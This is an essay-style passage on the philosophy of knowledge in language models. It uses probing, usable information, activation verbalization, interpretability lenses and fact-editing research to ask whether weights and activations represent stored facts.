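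Neither boundary fits the way people ordinarily talk about what someone believes or knows. They count stored content as known even when it takes a long time to recall, but they allow much less time for content that has to be derived. If you recall Konstantin's name after ten minutes of effort, people will say that you remembered it, not that you learned it. If you spend ten minutes working out 104 × 3,748, they will say that you found out the answer, even though you already knew the rules of multiplication.

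For language models, this suggests allowing more retrieval work for stored facts than for conclusions. If a model recites the kings of Nepal until it reaches Birendra, it can reasonably count as having held that fact, provided it retrieved his name from its weights. But a model that writes out a long calculation should not count as having held the result, even if it uses the same number of tokens. The result of a short derivation within one pass, such as the one from Dallas to Austin, seems appropriately described as "implicit".

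This combines Audi's distinction with Kirsh's measure, so applying it requires two kinds of evidence. The number of layers or tokens shows how much work the model did, but only experiments like replacing Texas with California can show whether that work was retrieval or derivation. If a model does both, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do for Austin, the fact can count as both stored and implicit, though the stored link may be too weak to produce the answer by itself.

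## Whether activations already contain what the weights could supply

When a model has read the name "Michael Jordan" but not yet the question, it could go on to give his sport, his team or perhaps his mother's name. This suggests an argument against the thesis that a network's activations contain everything it represents about its input:

1. A model represents, about its input, whatever it could bring to bear on it.
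2. Some of this is absent from the activations until something in the prompt asks for it.
3. So the activations do not contain everything the model represents about its input.

### What a model could bring to bear

The opening premise is too broad as stated. With a search tool, a model could retrieve much of the internet after reading Jordan's name, but hardly anyone would say that it represents all that material when it reads the name. Without a limit on reasoning tokens, the premise would also count every theorem the model could eventually prove as already represented.

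The premise is more plausible if it covers only facts that the weights store and that the model can retrieve in one pass when asked an ordinary question. The name of Jordan's mother would then count, provided the model can supply it. Chalmers could accept this version, since he thinks weights encode dispositional attitudes. Someone who thinks weights are more like Corina's muscles would reject even this version, because on that view the model has only the means to produce the representation.

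If the narrower premise is true, the argument depends on whether such facts are missing from the activations before the model receives the question.

Only measurement can show which stored facts an activation vector contains, because the vector has room for all of them. A vector of 12,288 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 196,608 bits. If a model stores a thousand facts about Jordan at 20 bits each, they need only 20,000 bits. The conclusions that follow from those facts need far more space. With ten relations for each entity, as in the earlier estimate, chains of four facts starting from Jordan lead to 10,000 conclusions, which would take 200,000 bits to list separately. Unless many of them coincide, the vector must therefore lack some of what the model could derive about Jordan, at least as separate items.

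### Why Shannon information cannot settle the matter

The usual measure of how much one thing reveals about another is mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. If half the athletes in a group play basketball and half play tennis, the uncertainty about an athlete's sport is one bit. If X reveals the sport, no uncertainty remains, so X contains one bit of information about the sport.

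By this measure, the activations contain the sport before the model has retrieved anything. If each name belongs to one athlete and each athlete plays one sport, the name determines the sport, so the prompt already contains all the information there is about it. The weights are fixed and the computation is deterministic, so the activations in every layer are a function of the prompt. By the data processing inequality, they cannot contain more information about anything than the prompt does.

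The starting vectors for "Michael" and "Jordan" together therefore contain the full bit of information about his sport. Every later layer does too, as long as different names still lead to different activations. These activations also contain full information about his mother's name and his shoe size, whether or not the model ever learned them. Even an untrained network with random weights contains all this information in its activations if they differ for different names. A measure that gives this network a perfect score can't show whether a trained model has retrieved a fact.

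### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them. For anyone else, they are almost useless. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed measuring information relative to a set of permitted decoders, V:

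I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

A decoder's loss on one case is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer after seeing X. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can achieve over all cases, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for decoders that see nothing. With base-2 logarithms, a decoder that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 has −log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.32 bits of uncertainty left. If V includes every possible decoder, the formula gives Shannon's measure.

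Suppose that a tiny network represents four athletes with three numbers each, and that one of its layers can change the third number.

| Name | Before the layer | After the layer | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | Basketball |
| Larry Bird | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | Basketball |
| Roger Federer | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | Tennis |
| Serena Williams | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | Tennis |

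Let V contain only linear decoders, which calculate a weighted sum of the three numbers, add a constant and convert the result into a probability. If the four names are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about the sport without the numbers. Before the layer, the numbers do not reduce this uncertainty for a linear decoder. Any weight that makes basketball more likely for Bird also makes it more likely for one of the tennis players, and the best linear decoder gives each sport a probability of one half. The usable information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits. After the layer, a linear decoder can read the sport from the third number, so the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Shannon's measure is one bit both before and after the layer.

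The layer could work like the key-value memories described earlier, calculating s(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + s(1 − x₁ − x₂), where s is ReLU, and adding the result to the third number. The first term equals 1 only for Bird, and the second only for Jordan. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that such gains don't violate the data processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that activations can have high total information about something but low usable information if they encode it in a highly nonlinear way.

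The comparison with coded messages has a limit, though. A coded message contains the enemy's plans, and a decoder needs only the method and the key to recover them. The name "Larry Bird" does not encode his sport, so the layer has to supply the fact about the world that links the two.

Usable information also depends on direction, whereas Shannon's mutual information is the same both ways. Xu and colleagues note that some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Because their measure reflects this difference, it is better suited than Shannon's to the reversal curse.

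Access to the activations can make a decoder do worse on a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the version of the measure for individual cases can be negative. For example, if the activations at the name of the actor Barry Sobel suggest a rabbi, a decoder that uses them might give "actor" a lower probability than a decoder without access to them.

Whether the activations contain a fact therefore depends on the decoder. If V also included small neural networks, the table's middle column would already contain one usable bit. If V included the model's own later layers, almost everything the model can recall about Jordan would count as contained in the activations at his name. The argument against completeness needs a decoder that contains no facts about Jordan, because the question is whether the weights have already contributed those facts to the activations.

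### How a probe can supply the fact itself

A probe starts without any facts, but it can learn some during training. If researchers train it on the activations of 300 athletes, with several thousand numbers for each, it may learn to recognize every athlete and memorize the sport, which would make it a lookup table. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, stress that a probe receives only the activations and not the prompt. This does little to prevent memorization, since the activations may be enough to identify the name.

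Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for this problem. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe could do well on this task only by memorizing each word's label. They called the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity.

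| Probe | Accuracy with real labels | Accuracy with random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large network could have reached almost the same score by memorizing words. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which would help a probe that memorizes.

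*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its own probing method scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, which would make it unselective, although other tests in the study suggested it was selective. If the probe alone were responsible, it should be able to learn the random labels from any activations, but activations that make words easy to tell apart evidently help.

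A control task also has to match the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only their position. One control therefore gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better than this second control, so they had detected more than position.

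For facts about people and places, a simpler precaution is to test the probe on names that were not in its training data, since a memorized lookup table would not help with these. The probe could still guess from the name, for example by associating an Italian surname with Italy. Interventions are still necessary to show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Such use is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects.

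### Probes for place and date

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes to predict the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations at the end of each name. They used Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and six sets of about 20,000 to 40,000 names each.

The table shows two results for the largest model. R² is the share of the variation in location or date that the probe predicts correctly, so 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues show that, apart from a scaling factor, R² is a form of usable information for linear decoders. The last two columns show the proximity error. If the probe's predictions for 7 per cent of other places are closer to the real Paris than its prediction for Paris is, the error for Paris is 0.07. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

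| Names | R² | Error, similar names in training | Error, whole group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| News headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Gurnee and Tegmark left whole groups out of the probe's training data because the probe might otherwise supply the locations itself. If the activations contained only the fact that a place is in France, the probe could still learn during training where France is on the map and put every French place near the middle of the country.

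When Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from a particular country, the error more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right place. They take this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorizes how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that the model might instead have a set of regions that don't follow national borders.

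An earlier study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), applied control tasks to geography by shuffling the correct answers among the places. It measured

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

An average error of 500 kilometres with the real locations and 2,000 with shuffled ones would give a score of 1 − 500 / 2,000 = 0.75. This score measures how much better the probe does than chance, but it would not show whether the probe had learned where each country is. Leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data tests for that more directly.

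Gurnee and Tegmark also tried putting a question before the name, such as what the latitude and longitude of the place are. This made little or no difference to the probes' accuracy. The models seem to retrieve approximate locations and dates whether or not they are prompted for them, so the argument against completeness needs a different example. The low score for New York can't serve as that example, because the model may not have stored where these obscure places are, or may have stored the locations without retrieving them.

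To test whether the models use this information, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons that respond to place or date, and used simple interventions to check that these neurons affect the models' output.

### Descriptions of activations in words

A probe usually reads one kind of information that researchers choose in advance. Some newer methods instead insert a model's activations into a second language model, which answers questions about them in words. The second model is a powerful decoder with many facts stored in its own weights. If it is given activations for "Michael Jordan" and answers that he played basketball, the activations may have supplied only the name.

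Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods of describing activations in words, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), mainly on models with eight billion parameters. In one experiment, a copy of Llama 3.1 used activations from another copy to answer questions about facts such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. It was right 64 per cent of the time on average with LIT and 38 per cent with Patchscopes. The same model also scored 64 per cent when it had only the original text, so access to the activations brought no overall advantage.

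They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations in layer 15. When a model answered from the reconstructed text alone, it did about as well as LIT on most of the questions. A description could therefore be correct because the activations revealed the prompt's text and the describing model knew the rest.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the model under study on facts about fictional people. The first version of these facts gave each person attributes, such as home country and favourite food, that one would expect from their name. The second version shuffled the attributes, and the third used invented names and attributes. The table shows how often LIT answered correctly when either model, or both, had learned these facts.

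| Model under study | Describing model | Home country | Favourite food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned attributes that fit the names | Learned none of them | 72% | 19% |
| Learned shuffled attributes | Learned none of them | 3% | 3% |
| Learned invented attributes | Learned none of them | 0% | 0% |
| Learned invented attributes | Learned the same attributes | 20% | 25% |
| Learned none of them | Learned invented attributes | 12% | 45% |

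The last row is the most revealing because the model under study had never learned anything about these people. A faithful description could have been right only by luck, or about 10 per cent of the time with ten equally common answers. The describing model did much better than that for favourite foods, so it must have drawn on its own knowledge. The 72 per cent in the top row is also poor evidence of access to the studied model's knowledge, since a person's country can often be guessed from their name.

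The zeros are harder to interpret. The model under study had learned the invented facts, so either it had not retrieved them in the layers that Li and colleagues used, or the describing model could not read them. A failed description therefore doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the activations. Li and colleagues suggest a better test using questions that the two models answer differently. If the describing model switches to the other model's answer when given the activations, it has probably read that answer from them.

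### Signals that a fact is available

Activations can also indicate that a model's weights store facts about a person, even when the activations don't contain those facts. Similarly, people can recognize a name and feel sure they know more about the person, but not yet be able to recall it.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often interpret. Some features distinguished athletes or films that the model could recall facts about from those it could not. Altering these features changed whether a chat model refused to answer. The features also affected the attention heads that normally carry a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt, so they seem to help control retrieval as well as indicate whether it is possible.

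In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024), Daniela Gottesman and Mor Geva trained a simple probe on a model's activations at a subject's name to predict how accurately the model would answer questions about that subject. The predictions correlated with the model's actual accuracy, even though the model had not yet read the questions.

Lindsey and colleagues later found related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport the made-up person Michael Batkin plays, features for declining to answer stayed active. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppressed the features for declining. Familiarity can be a misleading signal, because a name may be familiar to a model that lacks the particular fact, and the model may then give a made-up answer.

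These signals complicate the argument against completeness, because the activations can contain information about facts that are still inactive. But a signal that the model has stored many facts about Jordan does not identify his mother, or even show whether her name is among those facts.

### Verbalizable representations

A fact can be in the activations without being in a form that the model can readily put into words or use in a new task. Wes Gurnee and colleagues examined this further distinction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), using their Jacobian lens. The lens assigns each token a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later, on average over 1,000 texts. An activation's J-space component is the part that a small number of these directions can account for.

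This component is small. In the middle layers, it typically combines about 25 tokens and never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. It also holds few unrelated items at once. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were detectable at any point. But when it read a list of animals, most of the other animals became detectable within the first few words, including ones it had not read yet. A model that knows hundreds of facts about Jordan therefore probably can't have them all in this form at the same time.

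Facts outside this form may still be active. In one experiment, the model continued a text with lines of limited width, so it had to track how many characters each line contained. It broke the lines in roughly the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the lens showed numbers at 20 positions, and the model answered 46. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with ones for the sixties changed the answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

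The model evidently used the character count in both tasks, but it put the count into a verbalizable form only when the task required this. This matters for interpreting searches for facts such as the name of Jordan's mother. Rohweder and colleagues, using an adapted version of the lens, rarely found the mother's name among the top tokens after a person's name. The mother's name could be missing from the activations at that point, or present in a form that the lens does not detect.

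Another experiment gives better evidence that a stored fact can be absent from the activations until a later step. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. The direction for "spider" might already have included 8, in which case the replacement only exchanged one number for the other. To check this, they compared replacing intermediate concepts with replacing answers on many such prompts. Replacing the intermediate concept took effect earlier than replacing the answer, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to activate "spider" first and use it to retrieve the number of legs later.

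They also replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the corresponding answers for China. If the activations had already contained Paris, French and Europe in a form that determined the answers, changing only the country's direction should not have been enough. Across 16 such relations for countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries. In the failed trials, the model may have relied on something else, such as attributes that were already active when the direction was replaced.

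Removing the strongest J-space directions hardly hurt Sonnet 4.5 on multiple-choice questions, but made it much worse at answering trivia questions in its own words and at combining facts. This resembles the earlier contrast between recognizing an answer and recalling it. The researchers avoided removing tokens the model was about to output, so it is less likely that they simply prevented it from saying the answer.

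The lens gives a list of single tokens, so it can miss concepts that need several, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. It also doesn't show how the words on the list fit together, so a list that includes "Jordan" and "basketball" does not amount to the proposition that Jordan plays basketball. Chalmers makes the same point about concepts in general, noting that a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

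### Whether the conclusion follows

The argument against completeness works only if "absent" and "contain" have the same sense throughout. In Shannon's sense, activations that identify a name contain everything that depends only on that name, so the second premise is false for facts about Jordan. But this doesn't support the completeness thesis in any interesting way, because an untrained network's activations would also contain those facts in this sense.

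Activations probably lack some of the facts that the weights could supply, if containing a fact means that a decoder could get it from the activations alone. The number of a spider's legs seems to become active only after "spider" does, and the conclusions a model could draw soon become too numerous to fit in the activations. Many locations and dates are already there, but the claim only requires that some facts are missing. If a model represents the facts it has stored, it follows that it represents some facts its activations do not contain. Someone who counts only active content as represented can accept all the experiments and still reject that conclusion.

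This also affects how much a reader could learn from a log of a model's activations. A reader who saw that the model had registered "Michael Jordan" could add his mother's name to the log from an encyclopaedia, much as the describing models added facts of their own. The log would then be correct about Jordan but might misdescribe the model, which may never have learned her name. To find out whether it had, the reader would have to ask the model or examine its weights.

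## Whether weights represent facts or only produce them

In the toy layer described earlier, the association between Michael Jordan and basketball consists of a key that matches his name and a value that contains the number 3. Both are there before the model reads anything. They could be a record of the fact that Jordan plays basketball, or machinery that produces a representation of that fact when his name comes up. The calculation is the same either way, so inspecting the numbers more closely won't settle the question without an account of what a stored representation is.

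### Four positions

The most restrictive position is that only active states represent anything. On this view, the model represents Jordan's sport once basketball is in its activations, and until then it only has the means to do so. This is awkward as a general view of minds, since it implies that Harry represents nothing about plaid ties while he is thinking about lunch. Its defenders can reply that Harry still believes the ties are hideous, and that believing something doesn't always require representing it.

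Others hold that the weights contain stored representations. Goldstein and Levinstein say so directly, and Chalmers's remark that weights encode dispositional attitudes comes close. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, sets out the most literal version of this idea for people. He calls it "industrial-strength" representationalism and associates it with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum. It makes four claims:

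- Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge normally has a representation with that content somewhere in their mind.
- The representation is either present or absent, apart from brief or rare exceptions.
- It causes actions and further beliefs by interacting with other representations, because of what it represents.
- On each occasion, the person retrieves some particular representations and not other, closely related ones.

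Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, rejects this view. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he argues that an alien with the right dispositions, such as Rudolfo the tax lawyer, would have beliefs whatever its internal architecture.

The dispositions hold only if other things are equal. In Schwitzgebel's example, Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but not offer any to a thirsty guest because he is stingy. Similarly, a model that gives wrong answers on instruction could still match the pattern for believing the right ones. But the pattern also includes feelings such as surprise, so a model without experiences could match only part of it.

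Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reply that this account leaves out what causes a believer's behaviour. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. They argue that a disposition to act likewise needs a mental event to trigger it, such as the activation of a representation.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite a card-sorting experiment in which people told to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. They think the two groups represent the task differently, and that a list of dispositions would record the difference in performance without explaining it. The reversal curse is a comparable difference in language models, and the obvious place to look for an explanation is in how the weights store the fact.

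The remaining position is that content can be tacit, meaning built into how a system works but not explicitly represented in any part of it. Daniel Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation* distinguishes tacit content from explicit content and from content that follows from something explicit. A pocket calculator is a typical example of a system with tacit content. Dennett argues that every system needs some know-how of this sort, since a system that had to look up a rule before doing anything would also need a rule for looking up rules.

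### Following a rule without representing it

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes a program that looks for faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, because it could not have got that far otherwise. But its memory may contain no statement of that fact.

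Other information depends on a system's surroundings. A list of left and right turns leads to a particular house from a particular starting point, but someone with the list and no map can't work out where the house is. The information in a single layer's weights depends on the rest of the network in a similar way. The value vector (0, 0, 3, 2, 0) relates to basketball only because later layers treat the third entry as basketball.

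Cummins's main distinction is between representing a rule and executing it. He starts from Dennett's report of a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. Even if the program contains an instruction to do this, Cummins denies that it believes it should. The program represents the positions of the pieces and can use those representations as premises in its reasoning. It can't use the instruction as a premise. It merely executes it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

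Cummins accepts that the system contains information about deploying the queen, but he doesn't count this as even tacit belief or knowledge. He therefore agrees with Dennett that a system can work correctly without containing an explicit statement of what it relies on, but he is stricter about what counts as belief or knowledge.

By this standard, weights look like instructions, because a network doesn't receive its own weights as input; it multiplies its activations by them. The weights are stored in a file that a computer reads, but that file is data for the software that runs the network, not for the network itself. Cummins answers the same objection about the chess program. Its file is a database for the interpreter, the separate software that runs the program, and the chess program itself has no access to it.

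The reversal curse, in which a model can recall a fact in only one direction, fits this description too. Cummins compares an expert repairer, who follows the rule "if an appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in", with a novice, who believes that an unplugged appliance won't start. The novice takes longer because they have to work out what to do, but they can also use the belief for other purposes, such as predicting what will happen if someone pulls out the plug. The expert's rule doesn't support that prediction. A model with the reversal curse is in some ways like the expert.

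However, executing the chess instruction only moves a queen, whereas executing the Jordan association puts a representation of basketball into the activations, where later layers can use it. Cummins also describes an instruction that creates a representation, by updating the program's record of the board after each move. But that instruction does not contain the position of any piece, which comes from the opponent's move, whereas the representation of basketball comes from the weights. The layer adds a copy of the value vector to the residual stream, which is very close to what the warehouse model means by retrieval from storage. Cummins drew his distinction for programs that keep data and instructions separate, which an MLP layer does not do.

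### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that in some neural networks no particular weights store particular facts. One might expect to find such weights if the weights store facts. They conclude that if human memory works like these networks, then people have no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston. They do not claim that human memory does work like this.

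Ramsey and colleagues' argument depends on their claim that people ordinarily assume beliefs are separate states that have content and cause other beliefs and behaviour. They call these assumptions propositional modularity. Because people treat beliefs as separate, for instance, it makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator.

Another of their examples involves Inspector Clouseau. A butler has told him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the morning train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. People assume there is a fact about whether he used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

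Many older models of memory satisfy these assumptions. In a semantic network, a diagram of concepts joined by labelled links, each proposition has its own node. Deleting that node removes its proposition and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Ramsey and colleagues contrasted this with a small neural network they had trained to classify 16 propositions, such as that dogs have fur, as true or false. They trained another network on the same 16 propositions and one more. Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no group of them stood for the additional proposition. Since each weight helped produce the answers to many propositions, they concluded that it made no sense to ask whether the network's record of one particular proposition had caused a given answer.

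They also pointed out that very different sets of weights can give the same answers. The networks that classify "dogs have fur" as true may have nothing else in common. If so, a science of networks could not generalize about the state of storing this proposition.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to inferring what causes a network's answers from how the network stores a proposition. If no separate part of the network represents the proposition, the representation could still cause the answers, unless a representation must have its own separate part to be a cause. Ramsey and colleagues assume this requirement without arguing for it. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which causes the disease even if the complex of molecules that makes it up has no special significance in biochemistry.

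She also doubts that ordinary beliefs are as separate as the argument requires. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him, so a memory that could lose exactly one belief would not be much like his.

### How facts can share all their weights

A small example shows how a network can store facts in the same weights and still gain or lose them one at a time. Suppose that it represents each athlete by a pattern of four numbers:

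Michael Jordan = (1, 1, 1, 1)

Roger Federer = (1, −1, 1, −1)

Larry Bird = (1, 1, −1, −1)

The network multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means basketball and a negative total means tennis. With weights (0, 2, 0, 2), the total is 4 for Jordan, −4 for Federer and 0 for Bird, so the network has stored a sport for Jordan and Federer but not for Bird.

To store the fact that Bird plays basketball, we can add his pattern to the weights, which makes them (1, 3, −1, 1). His total is now 1 + 3 + 1 − 1 = 4, while the totals for Jordan and Federer are still 4 and −4. All four weights have changed, and none is used only for Bird. But subtracting his pattern would remove this fact and leave the other two intact. Egan mentions a simple network by Forster and Saidel that can also gain or lose a single distributed representation.

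The example works because the three patterns are orthogonal, meaning the dot product of any two is zero. At most four patterns of four numbers can be mutually orthogonal, so a fifth athlete's pattern has to overlap with at least one of the others. Suppose a new basketball player has the pattern (1, 1, 1, −1). Adding it to the weights would move Federer's total from −4 to −2. The network would still give the right answer for him, but if it stored enough overlapping facts, some of its answers would become wrong.

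Comparing the networks trained on 16 and 17 propositions can't show whether their facts were separable in this way. It shows that training on one more proposition can produce different weights throughout a network, as can adding Bird.

### What editing a fact shows

Meng and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing, also developed a method for changing a single fact in a trained model. They treat the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that produces the output Wk when it receives the key k. To change a fact about the Space Needle, they take the key that the layer computes at the end of that name and find a vector v that would make the model give the new answer. They then replace W with

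W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C is a matrix that summarizes which keys the layer tends to compute on ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, and C helps keep the effect on other keys small. Without C, the formula is the same rule that added Larry Bird. His total was 0 and had to become 4, and the dot product of his pattern with itself is 4. The formula therefore adds (4 − 0) / 4 = 1 times his pattern to the weights.

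In GPT-2 XL, this matrix has about ten million entries, and the edit can change nearly all of them. The edited models still usually gave the new answer, even when the prompt was reworded, and mostly kept their answers about other subjects. This is evidence against the idea that a fact can be changed separately only if it has its own weights.

A successful edit is limited evidence about how the model stored the original fact, because edits also work in layers that causal tracing does not identify. Peter Hase and colleagues found that the tracing result for a fact was almost no help in predicting whether an edit would succeed, once they accounted for which layer they edited. This may be because the model spreads each fact over several layers, or because an edit adds a new association strong enough to override the old one, wherever the old one is stored.

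Shi's 2026 experiments suggest that an old fact can survive an edit. After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on a woman's new citizenship, a phrase that referred to her country usually still brought up the old one. This should not have happened if the old association had been a single item that fine-tuning replaced. An edited fact can therefore be more isolated than Henry's memory of the phone, because the model can state it without drawing the obvious conclusions from it.

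Facts can also interfere with one another when researchers make many edits to the same model. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, reduces this interference by restricting each change to directions in which the keys for other stored knowledge have almost no component. This is like choosing a pattern for Bird that is orthogonal to those for Jordan and Federer. The restriction would be unnecessary if each fact were stored separately.

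### Dividing weights into parts

Editing a model tests whether researchers can write a separable fact into it. To find out whether training has already produced such facts, they need to break the trained weights into components.

In curvature experiments in 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues partly separated the weights used for factual recall from those used for logical reasoning, but they did not separate the weights for individual facts, such as that Jordan plays basketball and that Bird does.

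In the same year, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a finer method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It looks for components that add up to the network's original weights, each of which can involve any or all of those weights. It favours simple components, and sets in which only a few components matter for any given input. In the toy network, Bird's pattern would be such a component. It contributes to all four weights, but its contributions cancel out when the input is "Michael Jordan" or "Roger Federer".

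The tests used small networks whose mechanisms were already known. They are evidence that overlapping components can be recovered from trained weights, but they don't establish that a language model has a component for each fact.

Some networks store facts about different subjects in separate weights. In Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer models, each subject has its own row of weights, which is the starting vector that holds its attributes. Someone could change everything the model stores about one subject without changing the rows for the others, but the facts about a single subject still overlap in its row.

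Ramsey and colleagues' premise is therefore true of most individual weights, since a typical weight contributes to many facts. It is not true in general if directions or overlapping components count as parts of a network. It is uncertain how many facts in large language models have such parts.

Researchers can also sometimes answer the kind of question that Ramsey and colleagues thought made no sense for neural networks. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had two routes from Dallas to Austin, which is like finding that Clouseau relied on both his belief about the hotel and his belief about the train. But they did this by tracing and changing activations, so they identified the active contents but not the weights that stored them.

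### Standards for belief applied to weights

Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements for a belief-like representation concern activations. Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a mechanism by which a model internally marks a sentence as true or false and uses that mark to determine its output. There is no sentence to mark before a prompt arrives, so the requirements need some adaptation to apply to weights.

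Accuracy is the easiest criterion to apply to weights. Herrmann and Levinstein want a representation to be mostly correct on subjects where one would expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain its success. The strongest models in Calderon and colleagues' study could complete nearly all the facts, so the information their weights supply is largely accurate.

A probe can be accurate on one set of sentences without detecting whether a model takes them to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained for this purpose. The probes did well on simple statements, such as that Paris is the capital of France. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original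 sentences but not in the negated ones.

Negation raises a more basic difficulty for the claim that weights represent facts. An association between penguins and flying could help a model complete "Penguins cannot" as well as "Penguins can", so the association alone doesn't specify whether penguins fly. This also weakens Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's argument for representationalism that beliefs can be true or false because sentence-like representations can be. If the weights contain only associations, it is not obvious that they contain anything that could be true or false.

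Under the coherence requirement, beliefs must be logically consistent and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. The reversal curse and the missing ripple effects after edits are both evidence against the weights meeting this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein also want a representation to cover logical combinations, such as that Paris is in France and Proust was a French author. The weights probably don't contain a separate association for that conjunction, but a person's memory probably wouldn't either. It seems fairer to require that the model can form the conjunction from what it stores when it needs to.

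Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work for different subjects. Hernandez and colleagues' linear formulas work for only some relations, so storage in the weights is not uniform as measured by current methods. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence that activations don't fully meet this requirement either, and they expect better tools to reveal more uniformity.

The last requirement is that the model uses the representation as it would use a belief. Editing a model's weights changes its answers. But a fact that the model can recite and can't combine with other facts plays only part of the role of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four requirements as matters of degree. The weights do well on accuracy, partly satisfy the requirement of use, and do worse on coherence and uniformity.

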